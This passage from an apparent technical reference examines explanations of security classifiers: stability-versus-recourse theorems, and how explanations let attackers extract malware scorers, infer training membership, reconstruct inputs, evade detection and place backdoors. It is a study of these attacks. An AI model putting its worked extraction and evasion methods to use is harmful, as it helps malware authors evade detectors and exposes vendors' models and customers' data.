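where y is an input that the person can reach and that improves the outcome enough. Where several such inputs exist, the method may point toward any of them, and where none exists, it may return anything. For stability, Fokkema and colleagues ask only that φ be continuous, so that it has no sudden jumps. This is weaker than a Lipschitz bound, which makes their theorem stronger.

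In a simple example, a detector takes one measurement x and flags a file when x lies between −1 and 1. The file's developer, whose program is harmless, can change x by at most 1.

- At x = 0.3, raising the measurement by 0.7 clears the file. Lowering it would take a change of 1.3, which is too much, so φ must be positive.
- At x = −0.3, only lowering the measurement works, so φ must be negative.
- At x = 0, a change of exactly 1 in either direction clears the file, so φ may have either sign but can't be zero.

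A continuous φ that is negative just below 0 and positive just above it must equal zero at 0, the one value the recourse requirement rules out there. No attribution method can therefore satisfy both continuity and recourse for this detector.

Whether the two requirements conflict depends on the size of the permitted change. If the developer could change x by 1.5, both directions would work for every file between −0.5 and 0.5. The method could choose where in that range to switch sides, but φ would still have to pass through zero there. If the limit were 0.5, files between −0.5 and 0.5 would have no recourse, so the method could return anything for them. In that case, φ(x) = x would satisfy both requirements.

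Fokkema and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Apart from trivial cases, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse-sensitive and continuous. This holds for any positive limit on the change and any measure of benefit that depends only on the scores before and after the change. The result covers every method that returns a single attribution, including counterfactual explanations, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers only complete and linear methods.

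With the limit of 1, though, the rule φ(x) = x gives a useful direction for every flagged file except the one at exactly 0. But if the tool scales its attributions to a standard size so that analysts can compare them, +0.01 and −0.01 become +1 and −1, and two almost identical files receive opposite advice. Ignoring the exceptional points doesn't solve the problem for counterfactuals either. Fokkema and colleagues note that every point where the advice jumps has a neighborhood of people who could find a similar case with very different advice.

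They built a checker that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness, and tested explanation methods on 53 simple gray icons. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and three gradient methods all returned maps with the same value for every pixel. These explanations fail because following them brightens or darkens every pixel equally, or changes nothing, so the contrast never improves.

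The conflict disappears when the cleared inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them never enters the flagged region. Each flagged input then has a single nearest cleared input, which shifts smoothly as the flagged input changes. Linear detectors have this property, and so does an anomaly detector that clears one rounded region of normal behavior and flags everything outside it. The conflict remains for a detector that flags a region around a known malware family, because there are cleared inputs on all sides of that region, as in the one-measurement example.

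The theorem also assumes a feature that can vary continuously over a range wider than the permitted change. File sizes and connection lengths come close to this. With yes/no features, every function meets the continuity requirement, because a function defined only on separate points is always continuous.

A tool can avoid this conflict by returning a set of attributions. For a file at 0.3, it would list "raise by 0.7" and "lower by 1.3", and for a file at −0.3 it would list "raise by 1.3" and "lower by 0.7". As x moves from one to the other, these numbers change smoothly and the advice doesn't have to flip. However, the list has to include options that exceed the developer's limit, because removing them would make an entry disappear abruptly as x crossed 0. Fokkema and colleagues present the idea as preliminary, and also suggest describing the decision through more abstract features. In this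 example, the feature could be the distance from zero, since "move away from zero" is the right advice on both sides.

Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity before recourse, because people affected by automated decisions need to know what to change. A security vendor may choose differently, since malware authors want the same advice. If the vendor withholds it, the theorem no longer rules out continuous explanations, but the explanation then doesn't help a developer whose harmless program the product has flagged.

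### When stability is free

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the stability of an explanation depends on the stability of the model. A robust model, whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, therefore has stable explanations without extra measures. For other models, they prove that combining the model with a kernel that smooths its output gives strictly more stable explanations, but they argue that these explanations may be less faithful.

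A model whose output is robust to small input changes can still have unstable gradient explanations. The output of a ReLU unit never changes by more than its input does, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 when the input crosses zero. For gradient explanations to be stable, the slope must be steady too. In security, even a steady output is hard to assume, since altering a few bytes can be enough to evade a detector.

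Smoothing reduces fidelity to the deployed model. For a one-layer network, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that averaging the gradient over suitable random noise gives exactly the gradient of a smoothed network, so the averaged explanation is perfectly faithful to that network rather than to the deployed one. At an input of 0.05, the deployed ReLU unit has a slope of 1, but smoothing it with β = 1 gives a slope of 0.51.

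Whether this counts as a loss depends on the fidelity test. If the tester moves the input up or down by 1 with equal probability, the true slope has an infidelity of 0.45 and the smoothed slope only 0.23, because the smoothed slope accounts for both the flat and steep parts of the unit. If the tester moves the input by 0.01, only the true slope predicts the change perfectly.

Some instability is a fault in fidelity. If a model treats two neighboring inputs almost identically while their explanations differ widely, the explanations can't both be right. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* proves that when an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, the gap between their sensitivities sets a lower limit on the worst infidelity near the input. Reducing this excess sensitivity can improve both stability and fidelity. Smoothing an explanation beyond that point hides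 real changes in the model's behavior.

The experimental evidence on the trade-off is mixed. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tested MeTFA, which stabilizes attributions by random sampling and a statistical test, on images and text. MeTFA slightly lowered the fidelity of some explanation methods on the usual metrics but raised it significantly on new metrics designed to be robust to small changes. The same researchers proposed both the method and the new metrics, so the gain is mainly evidence that the measured effect on fidelity depends on the choice of metric.

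### When retraining changes the ranking

So far the model has stayed fixed while the input changed. Explanations can also change because the vendor has trained the model again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, study this case for rankings of features by their overall importance to a model. They ask for three properties:

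- Faithful: whenever a model gives feature j a higher attribution than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained version of the model.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with SHAP's sum rule.

By the theorem, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two acceptable models order some pair of features in opposite ways. To see why, suppose one model gives feature j a higher attribution than feature k, and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say j above k. Stability requires the same order for both models, but faithfulness to the second model requires k above j, which is a contradiction.

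Collinear features, which rise and fall together, easily produce such pairs of models. Suppose that in the malware scorer's training data the packed files were exactly the unsigned ones, and that they made up 30% of the files. Training could then determine only the sum of the two weights, 3.5. One run might give packing a weight of 2.5 and the missing signature 1.0, and another might do the reverse. Both models score every training file identically. The SHAP values for packing and the missing signature in a packed, unsigned file are 1.75 and 0.7 in the first model, and 0.7 and 1.75 in the second.

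Caraker and colleagues propose averaging these attributions over many models trained with different random seeds, a procedure they call DASH. Each feature in the example then gets 1.225, so the features tie. The tie is exact only if the set of models is balanced, with each feature dominating equally often. For real data, they suggest running a statistical test on the differences between models and reporting a tie when the test can't separate two features.

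On simulated data with two groups of five correlated features, single models reversed the order of 16–19% of the pairs within a group from one training run to another. Averaging 25 models cut this to 3–4%. The preprint's summary gives a figure of less than 1% for 25 models, which its own simulations don't support. One pair of features in a breast cancer dataset still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models. The preprint's formula puts the number needed for that pair at about 120 models, although the flips had already stopped at 50. Its formula for how strongly one feature dominates another also fits some cases poorly. For a correlation of 0.9 it predicts a ratio of 5.26, while boosted trees of depth three showed 1.30.

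The theorem depends only on the premise that equally good models disagree, not on these figures. Caraker and colleagues list the ways this premise can fail: the features may be uncorrelated, training may always produce the same model, or the training method may have a built-in preference among features. Correlated features are common in security data, where a connection that sends more packets usually sends more bytes too. Fixing the random seed would make one training run repeatable, but a vendor who retrains on new malware would still get different models. The premise is also supported by Warnecke and colleagues' copies of the PDF detector, whose explanations often ranked different features at the top than the original's did.

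Treating correlated features as interchangeable is less safe when someone is attacking. The two retrained scorers agree on every training file, but a malware author who signs a packed file with a stolen certificate breaks the correlation. If the file still writes an autorun key and has no version information, it scores 2.5 + 1.0 − 2.0 = 1.5 with the weights that favor packing, and the product flags it. With the reversed weights it scores 1.0 + 1.0 − 2.0 = 0 and passes. An analyst who sees a tie between the two features can't tell which scorer is running, and so can't tell whether this attack would work. Averaging produces a ranking that holds across versions but is less faithful to the deployed model.

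A product's explanations can be stable across retraining but not under attack, or the reverse. A linear scorer's gradient is the same for every input, but the ranking it gives may reverse at the next update. An average over 100 sharply curved networks might give the same overall ranking after every update, but an attacker could still distort the explanation of a single file. Caraker and colleagues don't test attacks on the input, but they do consider corrupted models. A single corrupted model can shift an average by any amount. A median would tolerate corruption in up to half the models, but it needs about 57% more models to be equally stable.

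## Leakage: what explanations give away

An attacker can learn a good deal from a model's predictions even when the product explains nothing. Measuring what an explanation gives away therefore means subtracting what the predictions reveal without it. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (September 2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, and they call this difference marginal leakage:

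marginal leakage = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q).

A is the attack and M measures its success. The attacker sees the predictions o and the explanations e, has prior knowledge K, such as a collection of similar files, and may send Q queries. Both terms use the same attack, knowledge and number of queries, so only the explanation differs. If M is an error rate, which is lower for a better attack, the order of subtraction is reversed.

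In one experiment in their review, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) ran a membership inference attack on a model of brain recordings. The attack was right 58% of the time without counterfactual explanations and 77% with them, so the marginal leakage was 19 percentage points.

Many published figures don't separate what explanations leak from what predictions already reveal. In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) trained an attack on a fraud detector's SHAP values, and it recognised training records with 61.67% accuracy. They measure leakage as the distance from the 50% expected from guessing, which includes anything the predictions alone would have revealed. They also trained the attack on records labelled as members or non-members and deliberately made the detector overfit, so the figure describes conditions that favour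 the attack.

### Five ways to obtain an explanation

A vendor might hope to solve the problem by switching explanations off for customers it doesn't trust. That closes only one route. Oksuz and colleagues found five ways in which attackers obtain explanations:

- **From the product.** The attacker submits a file and reads the reasons that come back, as any customer can.
- **By computing them.** The attacker sends many inputs and works out an explanation from the predictions, or trains a surrogate and explains that. The vendor doesn't have to release any explanations.
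- **From someone else's report.** The product explains a decision to its rightful reader, and the report then reaches the attacker through sharing, interception or theft.
- **Through privileged access.** An insider or auditor uses quantities that are normally available only during training or debugging, such as how strongly a training record influenced the model.
- **From a published summary of the whole model.** The vendor releases a simple surrogate that imitates the model on all inputs. Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2022) found that such a surrogate can reveal more about membership than the original classifier does. The vendor can't take it back after release.

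The second route is easy to underestimate, since anyone who can query a detector can run LIME on it. The formula for marginal leakage should therefore use a baseline attacker who gets no explanations from the vendor but can still compute any that need only predictions. Otherwise the result will exaggerate what the vendor's explanations add.

### One explained file gives away the scorer

A single reply from the four-feature malware scorer can reveal its weights. Suppose an attacker submits the flagged file and receives its score, 2.5, along with the four SHAP values. The attacker knows the file's features and the averages, perhaps from the vendor's documentation. Dividing each SHAP value by (feature value − average) recovers that feature's weight.

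| Feature | SHAP value | Value − average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed | 1.4 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Unsigned | 0.9 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Autorun key | 0.8 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Valid version information | 1.08 | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | −1.8 |

The file's three features contribute 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 4.5. Since the score is 2.5, the intercept must be −2.0, and the attacker has an exact copy of the scorer after one query.

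An attacker who doesn't know the averages needs two explained files that differ in every feature. The SHAP value for packing is 1.4 in a packed file and −0.6 in an unpacked one, so the weight is the difference, 2.0. The average is then 1 − 1.4/2.0 = 0.3, so the attacker also learns that 30% of the vendor's reference files are packed.

How much the explanation helps the attacker depends on what else the product returns. With exact scores and no explanations, the attacker would need five queries, one for the original file and one for each of four versions with a single feature changed. Unpacking the file, for example, lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5, so that feature's weight is 2.0. The explanation saves four of these queries. If the product returned only verdicts, the attacker could submit all 16 possible combinations of features and still not know the exact weights. SHAP values would reveal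 them at once, although the intercept would remain uncertain because it cancels out of the sum rule.

All of this relies on the attacker knowing that the scorer is linear, as the argument by Günther and colleagues implies.

### Copying larger models

Gradients can expose some neural networks almost as completely. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied a network with one hidden layer of h ReLU units:

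f(x) = w₁ × max(A₁·x, 0) + … + w_h × max(A_h·x, 0).

Each unit is either on or off for a given input. While no unit switches, the network is linear and its gradient is constant. When unit i switches, the gradient changes by exactly w_i × A_i, up to sign. The attacker can find such a change by picking a random line through the input space and repeatedly halving an interval on it until the endpoints are very close but still have different gradients. Subtracting one gradient from the other reveals the unit. After h searches, the attacker knows every unit except for its sign, and about 2h more queries determine the signs.

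The whole procedure takes on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the number of input features. For a network with 1,000 features and 100 hidden units, the attacker has to learn 100,100 numbers. Each gradient supplies 1,000 numbers, so the attacker needs at least about 100 queries, and the attack comes within a logarithmic factor of that minimum. Each prediction supplies one number, so an attacker without gradients needs on the order of 100,000 queries. The proof requires the vectors A₁ to A_h to be linearly independent, which excludes networks with more hidden units than input features. Milli and colleagues left networks with more layers as an open question.

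In experiments on image classifiers, a copy was trained to match the target's gradients as well as its outputs. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 prediction-only queries. For the same network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, it took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 prediction-only queries. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only tenfold.

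These 2018 results come from networks that were small even then, and the advantage of gradients shrank as the networks grew. The copy in the main experiments also had the same design as the target. When Milli and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to copy VGG11, gradients helped very little. But attackers didn't need realistic images. With random noise as input, 10 gradient queries produced a copy of the MNIST network that was 84% accurate, compared with 71% for 10,000 prediction queries.

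A later attack, MEGEX, by Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2024), uses gradients and needs no real data. According to Oksuz and colleagues, its copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 81.13% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while an attack limited to predictions needed 20 million. However, 2.5 million queries is still a lot for one customer to send unnoticed.

Counterfactuals also help an attacker copy a model, because each one shows a place where the model's decision changes. In 2020, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs used 1,000 queries with counterfactuals to train a copy of a model that predicts income, and the copy agreed with the original on about 93% of inputs. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) recovered decision trees and random forests (collections of trees that decide jointly) exactly.

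Tree models compare one feature at a time with a threshold, so they divide the input space into boxes, each with a single verdict. The attack assumes a service that returns the nearest input with a different verdict inside any box that the attacker specifies. It starts with a box that covers the whole input space and repeats three steps:

1. Ask for the verdict and the counterfactual at the center of the box.
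2. If a counterfactual exists, find the features in which it differs from the center. Its values for those features are thresholds of the model. Cut the box at these thresholds and continue with the parts.
3. If no counterfactual exists, the whole box has one verdict. Record it and move on.

Khouna and colleagues illustrate this with two measurements scaled from 0 to 1. The attacker queries the center of the square, (0.5, 0.5), and the service returns (0.5, 0.4), so the model has a threshold at 0.4 on the second measurement. Querying the part above that line then reveals a threshold at 0.7 on the first measurement. When no parts are left to explore, the attacker has a copy that provably gives the same verdict on every input, which training a surrogate can't guarantee.

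In the worst case, the attack may take on the order of 10 × 10 = 100 queries when 20 thresholds are spread evenly over two features, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 when the same 20 are spread over ten. No attack that divides the space in this way can guarantee a better ratio between the queries it uses and the fewest an all-knowing attacker would need. In experiments on tabular datasets, including income and credit records, the attack consistently needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, a 2016 exact attack on decision trees. PathFinding also requires the service to reveal which leaf of the tree an input reached.

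The result depends on a strong assumption about the service. A product that offers one counterfactual per file, perhaps not the nearest one, and doesn't let customers restrict the search reveals much less to an attacker. The result is best read as a limit on what counterfactuals can give away in the worst case.

### Recognising training records

Membership inference usually exploits overfitting: a model tends to be more confident about records it trained on. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, asked whether explanations show the same difference. Their simplest attack measures how much the attributions of one input vary across its n features,

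Var(φ) = (φ₁ − μ)² + … + (φ_n − μ)²,

where μ is the average attribution. If the result is below a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. Training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records. Records near the boundary are therefore more often outsiders, and the model's output changes quickly there, which makes the gradient large and uneven.

The malware scorer illustrates the mechanism if the product reports a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and explains it with a gradient. The flagged file has a score of 2.5, a probability of 0.92 and a gradient variance of 0.04. Without packing, it would have a score of 0.5, a probability of 0.62 and a gradient variance of 0.48. The attack would pick the packed version as the likelier training record. The gradient here is just the weights multiplied by a number that depends on the probability, so an attacker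 who sees the probability and knows the weights can compute the variance without any explanation. The explanation's marginal leakage is therefore zero. It would add leakage only if the product showed the verdict and the gradient but hid the probability.

In real networks, Shokri and colleagues found that gradients leaked training-set membership across a variety of datasets. Integrated Gradients and LRP leaked somewhat less. A trained attack that used the whole explanation did slightly better than one that used only its variance. In experiments on synthetic data, the explanation's variance revealed nothing about membership when there were few features, because members and non-members were equally likely to lie near the decision boundary. The signal grew with more features, then weakened once the model no longer learned the task well.

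*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) replaces the fixed threshold with a likelihood ratio. The ratio compares how likely each record's variance is for a member and for a non-member.

Some explanations disclose training records outright. Shokri and colleagues also examined a method that explains a decision by showing the training examples that influenced it most. The explanation for a training record's prediction often included the record itself, and an attacker could reconstruct almost the entire dataset when records had many features. Unusual records, including those of minorities, were at particular risk. A malware product that showed analysts the most influential training files would have the same problem if customers had uploaded some of those files in confidence.

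The marginal leakage from attributions was hard to find. *Please Tell Me More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared an attack on predictions alone with one that also used explanations from seven methods. It measured the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is the share of members the attack identifies when it wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand. This test is stricter than average accuracy, which can look harmless even when an attack identifies a few people with near certainty.

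| Dataset | Predictions alone | With explanations, range over seven methods |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 0.3–0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.1–0.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.5% | 0.2–0.3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.1% | 0.1–0.3% |

The differences range from −0.3 to +0.2 percentage points. A negative difference means that the attack used the explanations poorly or that the differences are noise. It can't mean that explanations protect anyone, since an attacker can ignore them.

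Liu and colleagues then designed a better attack. It uses the explanation to identify which pixels matter, blurs the most or least important ones step by step, and records how the model's confidence changes. These changes tend to differ between members and non-members. On CIFAR-100, the attack identified 2.2–3.7% of members at the same false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Explanations account for only part of the gain. Liu and colleagues also ran a version that altered segments of the image without using any explanation, and Oksuz and colleagues point out that it too did much better than the older attacks. Much of the improvement therefore came from querying the model repeatedly with altered images. Using the explanation improved the attack further, but by less than the headline comparison suggests.

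Counterfactuals offer another membership signal, because a record far from the decision boundary also has a distant counterfactual. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023) tested this on tabular data. In one setting with credit records, their attack identified 5.13% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, about five times what guessing would achieve. In several settings with income and diabetes data, it did little better than chance.

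### Reconstructing the explained input

The attacks above target the vendor's model or its training data, but an explanation also describes the input being explained. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in a study that Oksuz and colleagues review, used explanations to recover that input. Their attacker first submits inputs of their own to learn how features relate to SHAP values, then obtains a report that the service produced for another customer and infers that customer's private features from it. Luo and colleagues demonstrated the attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable models, and the features that mattered most to the model were the easiest to recover.

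For a linear model the recovery can be exact, as Toma and Kikuchi (2024) showed for linear regression with exact Shapley values. The malware scorer makes the reason plain. Once an attacker has the weights and averages, every feature in someone else's report follows from

value = average + SHAP value / weight.

Suppose a customer removes the file's name from an alert and posts it on a public forum, and the SHAP values are −0.6, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.08. The first gives 0.3 − 0.6/2.0 = 0, so the file is not packed. The others show that it is unsigned, writes an autorun key and has no version information. With yes/no features, an attacker who knows which features count against a file doesn't need the formula, because the sign of each SHAP value is enough. With measurements such as the size of a document or the hour of a login, the formula would give the actual value.

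The attacker recovers only the features that the model uses, so the file's contents remain private. Revealing those features may be harmless for a random piece of malware, but less so for a record of when and from where an employee logged in. The explained input need not have been in the training data, so its owner can lose privacy even if the model has memorised nothing.

Exact recovery depends on exact SHAP values and a linear model. Commercial services usually approximate the values, and for other models the attacker can only get an estimate. For images, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that adding an explanation to the prediction improved the reconstruction of the input, because a map of important pixels keeps much of the picture's layout. They also improved reconstruction for models that offered no explanations, by training a surrogate to supply them. *DeepLeak* (2026), a study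 of hardened explanations, found that maps drawn from a network's internal activations leaked more than gradient maps.

Explanations can reveal facts that the model never received. Duddu and Boutet (2022) removed sensitive attributes such as race or sex from the input but could still infer them from explanations, because other features served as proxies. In their experiments, they inferred the hidden attributes better from explanations alone than from predictions alone, and combining the two didn't consistently help.

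### Attacks on security classifiers

Most of these experiments used photographs, credit records and census data. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2021) are among the few who attacked security classifiers. They trained a copy of the target on the target's predictions and counterfactuals, which supply examples from the other side of the decision boundary. The targets included neural networks and boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. These copies were more accurate than copies trained on predictions alone, including those made by distillation, a standard way to train one model to reproduce another's outputs.

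Kuppa and Le-Khac used counterfactuals for two other attacks. In one, they inferred whether a record was in the training data by comparing it with its counterfactuals and their neighborhood. Their evaluation relied on average accuracy, so it doesn't show how many training records an attacker could identify with near certainty. In the other, which Nadeem and colleagues describe, they used counterfactuals to find the malware features that most influenced the verdict, then created training samples that damaged the classifier.

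Attackers can poison a classifier by corrupting its training data. A backdoor is a particularly discreet form of poisoning because the classifier behaves normally until it receives a file with a pattern that the attacker planted during training. Severi and colleagues (2021) used SHAP to choose which features of a malware classifier this pattern should involve. Their attacks succeeded up to three times as often as attacks based on a greedy search that didn't use explanations.

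That comparison is more informative about explanations than a comparison with guessing would be, because the greedy search is already a serious attack. But the "up to" figure is the best case, and the two attacks may differ in more than their use of SHAP. Withholding the SHAP values also wouldn't necessarily prevent the attack, since an attacker with a good enough surrogate could compute them without the vendor's help.

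In a related study of models that classify graphs, Xu and colleagues (2021) used explanation methods to decide where to place a backdoor. The attack often succeeded, while accuracy on clean data fell by only 2.5%, a drop that a model's owner who monitored only accuracy could easily overlook.

### Does a more faithful explanation leak more?

Explanations that match a model more closely may also reveal more about it, and some of the evidence supports this. In experiments by Shokri and colleagues, SmoothGrad and other methods that explain a prediction by querying altered inputs revealed less than plain gradients about whether a record was in the training data. They attributed this to the methods' reliance on unrealistic inputs, which can also make the explanations less faithful. Liu and colleagues found signs that better explanations came with greater leakage, though they describe the trade-off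 only as possible.

Other results don't fit this pattern. Milli and colleagues found that SmoothGrad helped an attacker copy a model nearly as much as the raw gradient did, so smoothing, which seemed to protect training records, did little to protect the model. Smoothed and integrated gradients were useful to the MEGEX attack on some datasets but less so on CIFAR-10. Khouna and colleagues compared exact nearest counterfactuals with rougher ones from a heuristic tool, using two older attacks that train a surrogate. The rougher ones produced better copies, probably because they were more varied and didn't all lie right next to the boundary. The exact attack on trees, by contrast, needs the nearest counterfactual.

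From results like these, Oksuz and colleagues conclude that leakage depends first on how closely the released signal matches the one the attack needs. Slopes and points near the decision boundary help an attacker extract a model, while a map of an image helps an attacker reconstruct that image. No type of explanation in the 25 studies was uniformly unsafe. A very faithful explanation can still omit the numbers an attack relies on.

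For the malware scorer, the table compares what the person who submitted the flagged file can learn about the scorer from one explanation with what a stranger can learn about the file from the same explanation. Both know which four features the scorer uses, and the stranger also knows which ones count against a file.

| Explanation | What the submitter learns about the scorer | What a stranger learns about the file |
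|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All four weights | Nothing |
| LIME | The weights of the three features present | All four features |
| SHAP | All four weights, if the averages are known | All four features |
| Counterfactual | Two changes together lower the score by at least 2.5 | It has an autorun key and no version information |

The gradient and LIME are equally faithful on the infidelity test that removes one present feature at a time, but a leaked LIME report reveals the customer's entire file, while a leaked gradient reveals none of it. SHAP did worse on the same test, yet it can reveal both the scorer and the file.

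An explanation with no fidelity to the model can't help anyone copy the model, but it may still expose the customer. Although the made-up explanation that credits everything to the autorun key is wrong about the scorer, it reveals to a stranger that the file writes that key.

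## Whether an explanation can be faithful, stable and non-revealing at once

Fidelity can conflict with stability, and a faithful explanation can help an attacker. This suggests that no explanation can be faithful, stable and non-revealing at once. The argument has four premises:

1. A faithful explanation lets its reader predict how the model behaves near the explained input.
2. An attacker can be that reader.
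3. Models change abruptly near their decision boundaries, so faithful explanations change abruptly there too.
4. Noise or coarsening can hide these changes, but it lowers fidelity.

A vendor must sacrifice one of the properties when all four premises hold, but each premise holds only in some settings.

### What a faithful explanation lets its reader predict

Whether a faithful explanation helps its reader predict the model depends on how one measures fidelity. SHAP satisfies the sum rule exactly, yet Bilodeau and colleagues proved that its reader may do no better than guessing about the model's behavior near the input. An explanation can therefore be perfectly faithful by the sum rule and still give an attacker no reliable information about that behavior.

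Even an exact gradient can mislead. Günther and colleagues consider models that look linear from a distance but have tiny, steep ripples. For example, the score 2x + 0.01 × sin(1000x) always stays within 0.01 of 2x, but its slope is 12 at x = 0 and −8 at x = 0.00314. Both gradients are correct, but neither shows that the score rises by about 2 for each unit of x.

Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as one that comes with a radius r and a rate δ, such that the explanations at any two points within distance r of the input differ by at most δ times the distance between those points. They prove that when the reader otherwise knows only that the model's slopes are bounded, a gradient with this guarantee is informative, but the gradient alone is not.

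An attacker can use this promise directly. Moving a distance t against a gradient of size g gives a score of at most

old score − g × t + (δ/2) × t².

Suppose a file scores 0.5, its gradient has size 2 and δ is 0.25. At t = 0.26 the bound is −0.01, so if r is at least 0.26, the attacker knows that the altered file will pass without submitting it. If δ is 25, the bound never falls below 0.42, so the attacker has to test the altered file. A guarantee that reassures an analyst can therefore also make it easier for an attacker to plan an evasion.

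### A faithful surrogate is a local copy

For one common measure of fidelity, the conflict with secrecy follows from the definition. The derivation below is this reference's own, but both definitions in it come from published work. Noppel and Wressnegger define the local fidelity of two classifiers F and G around an input x as

fidelity = share of inputs z near x for which F(z) = G(z).

Oksuz and colleagues say model extraction aims to learn a surrogate that agrees with the target on some set of queries. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (2020), a post on the machine-learning security blog cleverhans, also uses "fidelity" for one of the goals an extraction attacker may have.

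Suppose a vendor explains the verdict on x with a surrogate G that agrees with the model F on 95% of nearby inputs. An attacker who receives G can run it on those inputs, and so has a local copy of F whose accuracy equals the explanation's fidelity. If the vendor raises fidelity to 99%, the copy also becomes 99% accurate. The same is true of any explanation from which a reader can work out verdicts for nearby inputs.

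LIME's explanation of the flagged file in the four-feature malware scorer is such a copy. With its intercept set from the file's score, the explanation matches the scorer's verdict on all eight variations that LIME can produce by removing features, so its local fidelity is 100%. It matches on 13 of the 16 possible files, or 81%. The explanation wrongly flags three files that have valid version information, so an attacker who relied on it would overlook three ways to evade the scorer.

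An attacker who copies a model around one input still lacks the rest of it. If each explanation covered a tenth of the range of every feature, copying the whole model would take 100 explanations for a model with two features and a million for one with six. A malware author may need fewer, since the region around one file is often enough.

The derivation doesn't show whether an explanation leaks training records. If an analyst had written the scorer's four weights by hand, a perfectly faithful explanation would reveal the whole scorer but no training record, because there would be none. A vendor might train two models on entirely different files and get the same verdicts from both. Whether a record leaks depends on how much it changed the model, and the agreement between F and G doesn't measure that.

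### Who reads the explanation

Whether an attacker reads the explanation depends on the deployment. Oksuz and colleagues recommend naming three roles: the caller who requests an explanation, the data subject whose record it describes, and the adversary. A malware author who submits a file and reads the explanation has all three roles. When an outsider steals an analyst's report about a customer's document, the analyst is the caller, the customer is the data subject, and the outsider is the adversary. If only the vendor's analysts receive explanations, the malware author has to steal one or compute a substitute.

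*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) recounts Dwork's proof that any release of non-trivial information from a database lets some reader with the right background knowledge learn something new about a person in it. Statisticians had once hoped to publish useful summaries that would prevent this. The proof concerns databases, so it applies to explanations to the extent that they depend on training or reference data. It doesn't show that the amount leaked must be large.

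### Where explanations jump

A verdict changes abruptly at the decision boundary, but the underlying score can change continuously. The malware scorer's gradient is the same on both sides of the boundary, so it is a faithful explanation that never changes.

Explanations can also jump far from any boundary. In the one-measurement detector, the advice flips at 0, the point farthest from both boundaries. Gradients can jump wherever the score bends sharply, and the ripple example shows that even a bend that hardly affects the score can reverse the gradient. A vendor can reduce this bending through training, which removes much of the conflict between stability and fidelity for gradients, but some ways of doing this expose more of the training data.

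### What noise and coarsening cost

Adding noise to an exact number makes it less accurate, but a coarse statement can hide the number and still be true. The SHAP value for packing is 1.4, so "between 1 and 2" is correct and hides the exact weight. A fidelity test may or may not penalise the lost precision.

In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) tested whether protecting privacy has to lower quality. They attacked explanations from Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME to infer a sensitive attribute of the person each explanation was about, and tried three protections: synthetic training data, differentially private training and noise added to the explanations. In the best case, protection reduced the attack's risk by 49.47% while the model stayed useful and its explanations kept their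 quality. Hiding information therefore doesn't always cause a noticeable loss of fidelity, but even then about half the risk remained.

Adding noise to explanations can also hide little from an attacker. In one extraction attack that Oksuz and colleagues review, perturbing the explanations changed the accuracy of the attacker's copy of the model by at most 0.65 percentage points.

The table applies the argument to six difficult cases. The noisy row assumes that the product adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each SHAP value every time someone submits the file. The last row uses the detector with one measurement for a file at 0.3.

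| Explanation | Fidelity | Stability | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model computed this score", for every file | True, but useless for prediction | Never changes | Nothing beyond the verdict |
| Exact SHAP values of the linear scorer | Exact | Limited change for each feature switched | All four weights, if the averages are known |
| Raw gradient of a deep network | Exact at the input, unreliable further away | Can change sharply | Little from one reply without a limit on curvature, much more from many replies |
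| SHAP values with fresh noise | Typically off by 0.5 | Differs each time the same file is submitted | The weight for packing to within about 0.7 from one reply, or 0.07 from 100 |
| Only the sign of each SHAP value | Right about direction, silent about size | Changes only when a feature does | Which way each feature pushes the score |
| Set-valued: "raise by 0.7 or lower by 1.3" | Exact | Changes smoothly | Both boundaries, 1 and −1 |

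The noise hurts the analyst more than it hurts a persistent attacker. A single noisy reply ranks version information above packing about one time in three, although packing matters more. An attacker who submits the file 100 times can average out most of the noise.

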